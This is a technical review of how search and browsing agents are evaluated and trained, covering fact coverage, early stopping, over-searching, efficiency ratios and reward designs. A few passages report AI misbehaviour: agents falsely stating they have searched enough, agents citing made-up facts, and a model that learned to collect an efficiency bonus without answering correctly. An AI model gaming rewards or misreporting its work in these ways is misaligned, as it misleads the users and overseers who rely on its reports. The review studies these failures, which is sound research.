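An agent's own statement that it has searched enough is unreliable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests online shopping agents and finds that both successful and failed agents often state that they have looked at enough products. In all 50 of its failures on the harder tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements, but the best product was further down the results.

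### A test with a known list of facts

Coverage is hard to measure on the open web because nobody has a complete list of the evidence. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing the evidence. Its test, Mind-ParaWorld, has 1,608 questions about an imaginary future for real footballers, singers, carmakers and other people and companies. One question is which is higher in the 2027–28 season, Bruno Guimarães's ratio of fouls won to key passes or Rúben Dias's ratio of interceptions to fouls committed. The agent needs four numbers, which are Guimarães's 90 fouls won and 75 key passes, and Dias's 27 interceptions and 15 fouls committed. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.8, so the answer is Dias. A language model made up these numbers, so no model could have memorized them.

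Another language model simulates the search engine. It has the list of facts and returns four short news items for each query. At least one item contains the relevant fact if the query is about a single fact on the list, such as Dias's interceptions, but all four are vague commentary if the query covers several things at once. The agent therefore has to split the question into simple queries, with a limit of 32 turns.

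Chen and colleagues measure two things besides accuracy:

fact coverage = number of different required facts found / number of required facts

hit rate = number of queries that found a required fact / number of queries

If an agent found three of the four football numbers in six queries, and found none of them twice, its coverage would be 75 percent and its hit rate 50 percent.

Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 91.0 percent of the questions correctly when it was given all the facts, but only 18.4 percent when it had to search for them. It made about the same number of searches however difficult the question was.

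| Required facts | Accuracy (%) | Fact coverage (%) | Hit rate (%) | Search calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (easy) | 28.9 | 24.4 | 34.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 to 10 (medium) | 14.5 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| 11 or more (hard) | 9.7 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 1.9 |

This is clear early termination. Each call can find at most one fact, so an agent that makes 1.9 calls on a question with at least 11 facts can't cover more than about 17 percent of them, however good its queries are. The model could have found the missing facts by asking for them one at a time, and it had about 30 turns left.

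But the model had other problems besides stopping early, since its actual coverage on the hard questions was 2.2 percent, far below 17 percent. When Chen and colleagues added advice on writing simple queries, the model's overall hit rate rose from 23.8 to 42.6 percent and its accuracy from 18.4 to 27.2 percent, though it still made only 2.6 calls per question.

The score of 91.0 percent also needs some caution. Chen and colleagues began with 2,000 questions and removed 392 that failed automatic checks, including a check that another model could reach the expected answer when given the facts. High scores with the facts supplied are partly a result of this selection. A model given the list of facts also doesn't have to work out which facts matter, as a searching agent must.

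### Persistence and luck

The other agents show that low coverage can have different causes. These results are for searching without advice.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Fact coverage (%) | Hit rate (%) | Search calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 38.6 | 34.9 | 43.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
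| Qwen3-32B | 18.4 | 12.3 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 6.0 | 32.4 | 0.9 |
| Youtu Agent 7B | 5.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro had similar coverage. Flash made less than one call per question, but nearly a third of its calls found something, so it mainly needed to search more. Gemini 3 Pro made almost five times as many calls, and only about one in eight found a required fact, so it mainly needed better queries.

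MindWatcher, the top scorer, is the researchers' own model. Chen is the lead author of both *MindWatcher* (2025) and the Mind-ParaWorld paper, and both teams work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. MindWatcher and GPT-5 made almost the same number of calls, so MindWatcher's advantage comes from its higher hit rate. The simulated search engine rewards short queries about a single fact, a rule set by the same group that trained MindWatcher. A real search engine often returns something useful for a broader query, so GPT-5 might do relatively better on the web. When the models received all the facts, MindWatcher came fourth out of eight.

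Chen and colleagues also measured marginal gain, the average number of new facts that each successive call added, in the longer trajectories of three agents. For GPT-5 and MindWatcher, it dropped quickly over the first three calls and then fluctuated. MindWatcher's gain weakened after the 12th call and was close to zero from the 16th. MiniMax-m2.1 gained less at the start, but its gain did not fall sharply. It made at least 24 calls on more than 250 questions. The average share of queries that found a fact also fell for all three agents. For MiniMax-m2.1, it was 23 percent for the first call and 13 percent over the first 28 calls combined.

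Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and MindWatcher tend to stop before they have enough evidence, while MiniMax-m2.1 is better at detecting when it needs more. Early stopping is plausible for GPT-5, which made about ten calls on the hard questions and stopped with 8.4 percent of the facts. But MindWatcher's longest searches were finding almost no new facts by the end, so more searching of the same kind would have added little on those questions.

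MiniMax-m2.1's persistence gave it more coverage than GPT-5, but it was less accurate. On the hard questions, GPT-5 was right 22.1 percent of the time with 8.4 percent coverage, and MiniMax-m2.1 was right 15.0 percent of the time with 14.6 percent coverage. With an average coverage of 8.4 percent, GPT-5 can't have found every listed fact for more than 8.4 percent of the hard questions, so it must have answered at least 13.7 percent of them correctly without all the facts.

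Guessing probably explains some of these answers. One sample question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund will give more playing time to young players transferred between them. It has seven required facts but only two likely answers, so a football fan might correctly guess Dortmund without looking anything up. An agent may also not need every required fact, and the simulated search engine might sometimes return more information than its log records.

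Youtu Agent 7B is a more extreme case. When given examples of how to break up a question, it made only one search per 50 questions and found almost none of the facts, but it still answered 5.5 percent of them correctly. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent found the evidence, even when the agent can't rely on memory.

### Coverage on ordinary websites

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage on copies of ordinary websites. Agents act as staff or moderators for an online shop, Reddit and Wikipedia, and the first impression is often misleading. For example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent checks the order history. The researchers list the pages that an agent has to see for each task, and coverage is the share of those pages that it visited. They ran eight agents on a sample of 115 of the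 benchmark's 750 tasks.

An agent can get some coverage without doing anything if its start page is one of the required pages. Each Wikipedia task requires three or four articles, and an agent that never left a required start page would score between 25 and 33 percent. All eight agents scored between 28.6 and 33.3 percent on these tasks, so they probably did very little investigating. An evaluator can avoid this by not counting the start page.

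Agents can also visit a page without finding the evidence on it. In the shop and Reddit tasks, they often got beyond the start page but missed the information that should have decided the case. In 12.6 percent of all trajectories, agents cited made-up facts. Evaluators should therefore measure coverage from the log of what the agent did rather than from its own account.

The agents' decisions were often better than their reasoning. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7 percent for its decisions but 30.3 percent for its reasoning. Each task has only a few possible decisions, and an acceptable alternative to the best one earns 80 percent of the credit, so an agent can score fairly well without finding the evidence.

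Sakib and colleagues then gave the agents hints about where to look. Average coverage rose by 16.0 percentage points on the shop tasks and 9.0 points on the Reddit tasks, and decision scores rose by 11.4 and 7.9 points, so missing evidence had caused some of the bad decisions. On the Wikipedia tasks, coverage rose by 3.2 points, but decision scores did not improve on average, and five of the eight agents did worse. The researchers suggest that agents struggle to abandon a convincing first impression even after they find evidence against it. The gains from hints are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used two kinds of hint and reported the better result for each agent and website.

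### Testing for the cause

To confirm that an agent stopped too early or searched too long, an evaluator has to change how long the agent searches or what evidence it has.

The most direct test for early termination is to make an agent continue when it is ready to answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports such a test on BrowseComp, using a technique called budget forcing. One forced continuation more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19 to 27 percent. So on at least 8 percent of the questions, the agent had been about to give a wrong answer or none when it could still have found the right one. Further searching brought diminishing gains, and most of the agent's failures remained, so early termination explains only some of them.

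Raising the search limit, as Lee and colleagues did, is a weaker test because an agent that stops early may never reach the limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent left much of a larger budget unused and stopped improving, while an agent designed to account for its budget used more searches and became more accurate.

An evaluator can test for over-searching by making the agent answer early, as Xie and colleagues did to count unneeded searches. Doing this in a copy of the trajectory leaves the original search undisturbed. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) defines a safe opportunity to stop as a point where the agent is about to search again even though a separate model could already answer correctly from the material collected so far.

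That definition depends on the reference answer, which the agent doesn't have. An agent with a correct first guess may have good reason to check it, and *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* warns that a right answer does not mean the evidence is complete. Forced answers therefore show how many searches an agent could have saved if it had known the reference answer, which is more than a real agent could save.

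The agent's own judgments are a fairer basis for a stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues asked agents whether each result was useful, and compared what the agents did with a rule of answering after five results in a row that they judged useless. They found that agents rarely stop because they judge the results useless.

Qwen3-32B's score on Mind-ParaWorld rose from 18.4 to 91.0 percent when it was given the missing evidence, which shows that it could use the facts. The result does not show whether the model had lacked them because it stopped searching early or because it wrote poor queries. To separate these causes, an evaluator could force the agent to keep searching without any advice and, in a separate test, give it advice without changing the number of searches.

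### Agents that get stuck

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, forced seven agents to answer after every step on BrowseComp-Plus questions. The agents could reply "no candidate" if they did not have enough evidence, which discourages guessing. Most came close to their final accuracy within several steps, but GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving gradually. The agents also found fewer new documents as they went on and kept returning to ones they had already seen.

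Soudani and colleagues then built a controller that, after each step, lets an agent continue, sends it in a new direction, or makes it answer. The decision depends mainly on how many of the latest documents are new, but also on how much of the question the evidence covers, how different the latest query is from the one before, and whether the search has drifted off topic. When an agent is stuck, another model reviews the search and writes a very different query.

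The table gives results for five of the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, with and without the controller. Recall here means the share of relevant documents that the agent retrieved.

| Agent | Search calls | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9 → 47.9 | 48.4 → 59.0 |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8 → 51.3 | 64.9 → 67.2 |
| ReAct | 35.3 → 25.4 | 35.7 → 39.1 | 60.9 → 62.6 |
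| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 → 21.7 | 30.5 → 29.7 | 40.1 → 48.0 |
| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7 → 12.0 | 18.6 → 30.5 |

Across all seven agents, the controller cut an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Some of Tongyi DeepResearch's ten-point gain may have come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is used by both the controller and the component that writes new queries, and is probably stronger than the agent's own model. WebWeaver and ReAct already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still gained about 3.5 points each with roughly 30 percent fewer searches, which is better evidence that the controller's advice itself was useful.

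AgentCPM-Report was the only agent that searched more with the controller than without it. Soudani and colleagues say it had been stopping too early, and the rise of nearly 12 points in its recall supports this. But its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so it mostly failed to turn the extra evidence into correct answers.

A long search that makes no progress may need a new direction more than an early stop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found long unproductive tails in failed searches, and Soudani and colleagues describe an example. The question was about an actress and a couple imprisoned for producing a play in the early 1970s. Without the controller, Tongyi DeepResearch spent 89 steps on similar queries, found no relevant documents and never answered. The controller inferred that the country was probably under political repression, tried Turkey without success, and then tried Greece under its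 military junta. That query found five key documents, and the agent answered correctly after 13 steps. Stopping the search early would have saved time but left the question unanswered.

The controller can also stop an agent too soon. In another case, Tongyi DeepResearch was looking for a short film and had found a document describing it. When one more query to check returned nothing new, the controller prompted it to answer. Its answer didn't name the film, so it counted as wrong. Without the controller, the agent had given the right title, *Lipstick*, after 37 steps. On NeuCLIR, a set of 74 complex research topics, the controller halved AgentCPM-Explore's searches but reduced its recall from 52.1 to 42.5 percent.

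The controller's effect depends on which signals it uses. When Soudani and colleagues removed the signal about new documents, the controller cut GLM-4.7's searches on BrowseComp-Plus from 50.3 to 14.7 per question, and accuracy fell from 32.0 to 26.9 percent. With all the signals, GLM-4.7 made 36.8 searches per question and reached 34.9 percent accuracy.

Another approach is to list the claims an answer needs and stop searching once the evidence supports all of them. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) found that this reduced redundant searching with little loss of accuracy. The reduction was larger when the list came from human annotations than when a model wrote it from the question, so part of the difficulty is knowing what evidence is needed.

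### Measuring over-searching

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, measure over-searching at two levels. The question-level ratio covers only questions that the model can answer from memory:

question-level ratio = questions where the agent searched anyway / questions it could answer without searching

The step-level ratio covers individual searches:

step-level ratio = redundant searches / all searches

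In their main text, Tang and colleagues describe a redundant search as one that comes after the agent has enough evidence. But the formula in their appendix counts a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the documents the search returned. It does not check whether earlier searches had found enough to answer the whole question. Suppose an agent has to find the birthplace of a film's director. If the model already knows who directed the film, searching for the director's name is redundant under this formula, even if it is the agent's first search.

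*Search Wisely* (2025) uses a similar test for over-searching and adds an under-search rate, the share of non-search steps in which the agent's answer doesn't match a reference answer. This rate is only a rough measure of early termination, because the agent might have made some of those mistakes even if it had searched.

SAAS is a training method that aims to reduce both kinds of over-searching. For each training question, the model makes four attempts without search and four with it. If at least two of the attempts without search succeed, the question counts as not needing search, and every search reduces the reward. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt. Wrong answers get no search penalty, so the model can't raise its reward by giving up early.

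Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with training that rewarded only correct answers. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from 2024, across seven question sets.

| | Reward for correct answers only | SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50.2 | 48.7 |
| Searches per question | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Question-level ratio (%) | 100 | 45.9 |
| Step-level ratio (%) | 15.4 | 6.3 |

SAAS removed two-thirds of the searches and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. With two other small models, it removed about half and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The model trained only on correct answers searched on every question, even those it could have answered from memory.

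The step-level ratio seems to miss a lot of over-searching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia pages, only 3.7 percent of searches were redundant by this measure before SAAS. SAAS cut searches from 3.86 to 1.18 per question while accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, so most of the searches it removed were unnecessary, even though they had not counted as redundant. They may have been attempts to find something the agent had already found, which the description in the main text would include.

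The effect on accuracy also varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, which mostly asks for single facts, Qwen2.5-7B made 75 percent fewer searches and was just as accurate. On HotpotQA, which requires evidence from more than one page, searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96 per question and accuracy fell from 57.6 to 53.6 percent. Some of the searches dropped on HotpotQA had been useful, so reducing over-searching on easy questions came with some early termination on harder ones.

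Simpler penalties did more damage. When Tang and colleagues applied the same fixed penalty to every search, the model began to avoid searches it needed. Its accuracy stayed below that of the model trained only on correct answers, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. The timing of the penalty also mattered. SAAS normally introduces a penalty only after the model has learned to search. When the penalty applied from the start, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, and its accuracy was 40.9 percent instead of 45.8.

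## Why a ratio favours agents that stop early

An agent that stops early usually gets a lower F1, but it can get a higher F1 per source because the first few sources tend to add the most to F1. Dividing F1 by effort can therefore rank an agent that gave up above one that completed the task. The strength of this bias depends mainly on how answer quality grows as the agent searches.

### Diminishing returns

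Suppose an agent's F1 after n sources follows this invented gain curve, where e is about 2.718:

F(n) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−n/10))

The curve starts at zero and levels off just below 0.8. Each source closes a little under a tenth of the remaining gap.

| Sources | F1 | F1 added by the last source | F1 per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
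| 20 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

After one source the answer is almost worthless, but its F1 per source is nearly four times that of the answer after 40.

F1 per source is the average amount of F1 added by the sources so far, so a new source that adds less than the average lowers it. If each source adds less than the one before, every source after the first lowers the average, and the ratio is highest at one source. This holds for any gain curve that starts at zero and has diminishing returns.

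Real agents show the same pattern. On the BrowseComp gain curve from Lin, Liew and colleagues, accuracy per turn was 8 points without tools, 4.5 with the 10-turn limit and 1.4 with the 150-turn limit, so the agent scored best on this ratio when it didn't search.

### When the best ratio comes later

The ratio can peak after the first source. An agent also has to read its instructions, plan the search and write the answer, however many sources it uses. If this fixed overhead is equivalent to using 10 sources, the ratio becomes F(n) / (n + 10), which peaks at about 11.5 sources. Stopping sooner lowers the ratio because the agent has the same overhead but gives a poor answer. But F1 at the peak is only 0.55, so an agent that maximises the ratio still stops well before its answer is as good as it could be.

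Even a fixed overhead equal to one source moves the best stopping point from one source to four. Adding one to every count to avoid dividing by zero therefore also weakens the bias toward stopping early. Dividing by tokens or money has a similar effect, because both include some of the fixed overhead. However, total token counts penalize long searches more heavily, because they include rereading.

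The bias towards stopping early is stronger when an agent can answer from memory. Suppose the agent has an F1 of 0.2 before it searches and the curve still levels off at 0.8. With a fixed cost of 10 sources, the stopping point that maximises the ratio falls from 11.5 sources to about 7. With no fixed cost, the ratio is infinite at zero sources.

The ratio peaks later if the agent scores nothing until it has combined several facts. For example, it cannot answer the football question about Guimarães and Dias without four numbers. Suppose that after n sources the agent has found each number with probability 1 − e^(−n/10), independently of the others, and that it answers correctly 80 percent of the time once it has all four. Its chance of answering correctly is then 0.8 × (1 − e^(−n/10))^4. That is less than one in 10,000 after one source, and the ratio peaks at about 23 sources. But a test usually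 mixes questions like this with easier ones, which can produce enough quick successes to move the peak earlier again.

### Foraging for food and information

Ecologists have studied a similar problem in animals. A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties, but flying to another bush takes time. The biologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem gives a rule for when to leave. An animal should leave a patch of food when its intake falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (Charnov, quoted in Dunning, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*). *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) traces the underlying model to Charnov's work in 1973.

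If F(t) is the food gained after time t in a patch, F′(t) is the rate at which food is coming in at that moment, and T is the travel time between patches, the best time to leave satisfies

F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

The right-hand side is the average rate of intake, including travel. This condition maximizes F(t) / (t + T), the ratio from the fixed-cost example with travel time replacing the fixed cost. With the same curve and a travel time of 10, the bird should leave after about 11.5 units, when both rates have reached 0.025. If the bushes are farther apart and the travel time is 40, it should stay for about 19 units. With no travel time, it should leave almost at once, as the agent with no fixed cost gets its best ratio from a single source.

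Stephens lists the assumptions of the patch model in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*. The gain curve must start at zero but only has to bend down "eventually", so the model also covers a slow start like the one in the four-number question. The model also assumes that the forager knows the curve in advance. A search agent doesn't have this information, so even one built to maximize its ratio would have to guess when to stop.

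Leaving early helps the bird because it can go to another bush. Dunning notes that some patch models depend on the forager visiting several patches in one outing. In 1,000 units of time, a bird that leaves each bush after 11.5 units visits about 46 bushes and gains about 25 units of food. A bird that stays at each bush for 40 units of time visits 20 bushes and gains about 16 units of food.

When a user has only one question, the sources saved by stopping early can't be used to answer another. Stopping after 11 or 12 sources saves about 28 sources but gives an F1 of about 0.55 instead of 0.79. The agent should keep reading as long as the next source improves the answer by more than the source costs. If a perfect answer is worth $5, a partial answer is worth a proportional amount, and each source costs two cents, the agent should read about 30 sources and reach an F1 of 0.76.

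*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) applies foraging theory to people looking for information. Its patch models describe how people divide their time when information comes in clusters. It also models "scent", the cues people use to judge whether something is worth pursuing, and "diet", the choice of which items to pursue.

Within one question, a website or a line of inquiry can be a patch. The museum agent was right to leave the tourist board's page once it had read the list, because other pages might have listed more museums. Soudani and colleagues' controller similarly sends an agent in a new direction when the agent stops finding new documents. A falling rate of discovery is therefore a good reason to look elsewhere, but a weaker reason to stop and answer.

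### Points per call on Mind-ParaWorld

The bias is clear on Mind-ParaWorld, the test with invented facts about the future. Chen and colleagues published the pass rate and average number of search calls for 12 agents that searched without advice. The last column is a new calculation that divides the pass rate by the average number of search calls.

| Agent | Pass rate (%) | Search calls | Points per call |
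|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.4 | 1.9 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| Youtu Agent 7B | 5.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| MiniMax-m2 | 25.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| MindWatcher 32B | 38.6 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 33.2 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
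| Tongyi DeepResearch | 7.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The three most accurate agents rank seventh, ninth and eleventh by the ratio. Youtu Agent 7B ranks above all three, although it fails almost 95 percent of the questions. The top four agents each made fewer than two calls per question. A low call count does not guarantee a high rank, since Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 1.4 calls per question and still ranks tenth.

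Youtu found almost none of the required facts, so its high rank comes mostly from guessing. In the test with examples, it nearly stopped searching but its pass rate stayed the same, which raised its ratio from 7.5 to about 270 points per call.

A rough correction is to treat 5.5 percent as the score for guessing and subtract it from every agent's pass rate. Youtu then falls to about zero points per call and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.4, but Qwen3-32B still scores 6.7, compared with 3.8 for MindWatcher. The correction is imprecise because other agents may guess better or worse than Youtu. The results suggest that guessing explains Youtu's rank, while Qwen3-32B probably benefits from diminishing returns, since it answers some of the easier questions after a search or two and gives up on the rest.

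### When a ratio is useful

A ratio is more informative when the agents it compares are about equally accurate. A higher ratio then mostly means less effort, and agents can often save a lot of it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 trajectories of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that can require web search, files and code. They judged that the agents could have skipped 68 percent of the tool calls, or merged them with others, without losing the evidence for their answers. On one task, three versions of the larger model all answered correctly, using 15, 3 and 7 calls.

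Like the forced early answers described above, these figures rely on hindsight. But some of the waste could have been avoided without it, such as calls that repeated an earlier call and got the same result. When two agents have similar accuracy and one keeps repeating calls, that agent's ratio will usually be lower.

A rate is also the right target when there are more questions than the budget can cover and every correct answer is worth the same. For example, a company might want to fill in as much of a database of 100,000 small businesses as possible. If Mind-ParaWorld's averages held, Qwen3-32B could use 1,000 search calls to attempt about 520 questions and get 96 right. MindWatcher would attempt about 115 and get 44 right, so the ratio correctly favours Qwen3-32B.

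But Qwen3-32B would also give about 425 wrong answers, compared with about 70 from MindWatcher. Qwen3-32B's advantage therefore depends on wrong answers being harmless or easy to detect, and on having enough questions. With only 100 questions, Qwen3-32B would get 18 right and leave about 800 calls unused, while MindWatcher would get 39 right within the same budget.

### When efficiency becomes a training reward

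A biased ratio does more damage when developers train an agent to maximize it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more common. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 divided by the number of calls, and a wrong answer receives zero. If an agent is right 10 percent of the time after one call and 60 percent after ten, its average reward is 0.10 for one call and 0.06 for ten. Training would push it towards making one call, with an accuracy of 10 percent.

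Another option is to reward correct answers and add a separate bonus for making few calls. But an agent can then earn the bonus without answering correctly. Wang and colleagues, who developed the OTC training method, found that their model did exactly this when they added the two rewards together. OTC multiplies them instead:

reward = correctness × efficiency

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a quick wrong answer scores 0. In the version of OTC that compares several attempts at the same question, efficiency depends on the fewest calls any correct attempt has needed so far. An attempt that matches this minimum has an efficiency of 1. If the minimum is two calls, a correct attempt that makes four has an efficiency of 0.87.

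Multiplying does not fully remove the incentive to stop early. If one attempt guesses the right answer without searching, the minimum becomes zero, and from then on every search lowers the reward. In the search experiments, a correct answer after four calls then receives half the reward of one after none. Suppose the agent is right 50 percent of the time without searching and 80 percent of the time after four searches. Its average reward is 0.50 without searching and 0.40 after four searches, so training favors the less accurate behavior. Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that OTC preserves accuracy, but they assume an ideal model that can answer every question correctly.

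In practice, the effect on accuracy varied. Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers, using two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. These results are for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Each arrow points from Search-R1's result to OTC's.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy (%) | Search calls | Correct answers per call |
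|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 0.23 → 0.35 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 0.28 → 0.44 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 0.14 → 0.43 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 0.24 → 0.45 |

Correct answers per call rose by more than half even for the 3B model trained with PPO, which lost almost five points of accuracy. The ratio alone does not show that loss. The other three models kept their accuracy or improved, probably because one search is enough for most of these questions. Wang and colleagues also think that penalising searches makes models rely more on their own reasoning.

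*ToolSciVer* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that checks scientific claims, using tools that extract information from charts and other content. Adding OTC's efficiency term raised the model's accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two tests, while its tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim. Both versions had a prompt that encouraged tool use, so some of the calls were probably unnecessary.

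### Rewards that protect useful searches

OTC did worse on longer searches. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model in three ways and tested each version on BrowseComp, with up to 60 turns, and on HLE-Verified, a set of difficult questions from many fields, with up to 100 turns.

| Version of the model | BrowseComp accuracy (%) | BrowseComp turns | HLE-Verified accuracy (%) | HLE-Verified turns |
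|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.6 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 4.4 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.2 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 9.9 |
| OTC | 29.4 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 4.6 |
| CRISP | 35.7 | 26.3 | 33.4 | 6.6 |

Compared with rewarding only correct answers, OTC cut turns on BrowseComp by about a third but lowered accuracy by almost seven points. CRISP cut turns by 15 percent and lowered accuracy by half a point, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of about 260 questions. Dividing accuracy by turns would rank the four versions in the reverse order of their accuracy, with the untrained model first at 1.5 points per turn.

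CRISP penalizes only the steps that seem unnecessary. A large model works backward through finished trajectories from the final answer, deciding whether each step provided evidence for it or led to a later step that did. A smaller model learns to make the same judgments in one reading. During training, the reward for a correct answer is

reward = 1 + 0.1 × useful steps / (useful steps + 0.7 × other steps)

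A wrong answer scores zero. A correct answer scores 1.07 if two of three steps were useful and 1.10 if all three were.

The small weight of 0.1 itself helps guard against favouring agents that stop too early. An agent that is right 50 percent of the time after a short search earns at most 0.55 on average, while one that is right 80 percent of the time after a long search earns at least 0.80. OTC's penalty can be much larger, so comparing it with CRISP does not show how much of CRISP's advantage comes from recognizing useful steps and how much from its milder penalty for waste.

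There is some evidence that the method can identify useful steps. Mo and colleagues took 100 trajectories from the model trained only on correct answers, removed the final answers and let the model continue from different parts of each trajectory. It got 35 percent right with the full trajectory, 33 percent with only the steps labelled useful, and 27 percent with only the remaining steps. On BrowseComp, CRISP also led the agent to make 5.5 fewer search calls per question but open 0.8 more pages, so it followed up more of what it found. But the method may count a search that rules out a wrong candidate as unnecessary, because that search adds no evidence for the final answer.

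At worst, an efficiency reward can train an agent to stop searching altogether. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with OTC, it was making only 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps. The 9B and 4B models did not collapse this way. OTC bases its target on the model's own attempts, so the target can fall as the attempts get shorter. Once every attempt makes the same number of calls, training also has no differences in calls to learn from.

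CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, sets a budget for each training question in advance, based on the essential steps in a known successful trajectory. It then calculates a cost for each attempt:

cost = calls / budget + share of the needed evidence that the agent did not find

Repeated calls count twice. A correct answer earns a reward above 1 if its cost is below 1, and a reward below 1 if its cost is above 1. With a budget of four calls, a correct guess made without any calls has a cost of 1, because all the evidence is missing, and earns 1. A correct answer that finds all the evidence in two calls has a cost of 0.5 and earns about 1.23 at the standard setting. A wrong answer with no calls earns nothing. The method also adds the known successful trajectory to each group of attempts, so that training still has a better example for comparison if the model starts failing without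 searching.

With these safeguards, models of all three sizes kept searching throughout training. On GAIA, the 27B model's accuracy in its low-effort mode rose from 51.3 to 57.4 percent, while its calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per question. An OTC version saved before the collapse reached 52.1 percent with 5.6 calls. For the 9B model, more than half the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had ended in wrong answers.

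However, CARE-PO did not eliminate early stopping. On GAIA, about a fifth of the calls that the 9B model's low-effort mode removed had been necessary, although its accuracy barely changed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions need only a few searches and there is less waste to remove, its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent.

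## Ways to compare agents on quality and cost together

Dividing quality by effort fixes the trade-off between them. An agent that makes twice as many searches has to be twice as accurate to get the same score, regardless of the value of a correct answer. The alternatives either report quality and cost separately or let the user set that value.

### Pareto frontiers

The simplest alternative is to plot each agent's quality against its cost and cross out every agent that another one beats. One agent beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. The agents that remain form the Pareto frontier.

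On Mind-ParaWorld, the test with invented facts about the future, eight of the twelve agents in the earlier table are on the frontier for pass rate and search calls. Gemini 3 Pro is not, because Kimi K2 had a higher pass rate (20.7 percent against 18.4) and made fewer calls (3.2 against 4.4), so it is the better of the two however these measures are weighted.

But the frontier doesn't determine which of the eight agents to use, and some of them are poor. The agent that makes the fewest calls is always on the frontier, so Youtu Agent 7B is there despite failing almost 95 percent of the questions. A tiny difference in calls can also put an agent on the frontier. GPT-5 is there only because it averaged 8.64 calls to MindWatcher's 8.72, though MindWatcher's pass rate was five points higher.

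In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed why agents should be compared on cost as well as accuracy. They retested three elaborate coding agents and some very simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One baseline ran a model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. None of the three agents was significantly more accurate than this baseline, but two cost over 50 percent more and the third cost over 50 times as much.

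Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, later drew frontiers for nine models on nine benchmarks, some of which involve searching the web. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks with cost measured in dollars, but for three with cost measured in tokens.

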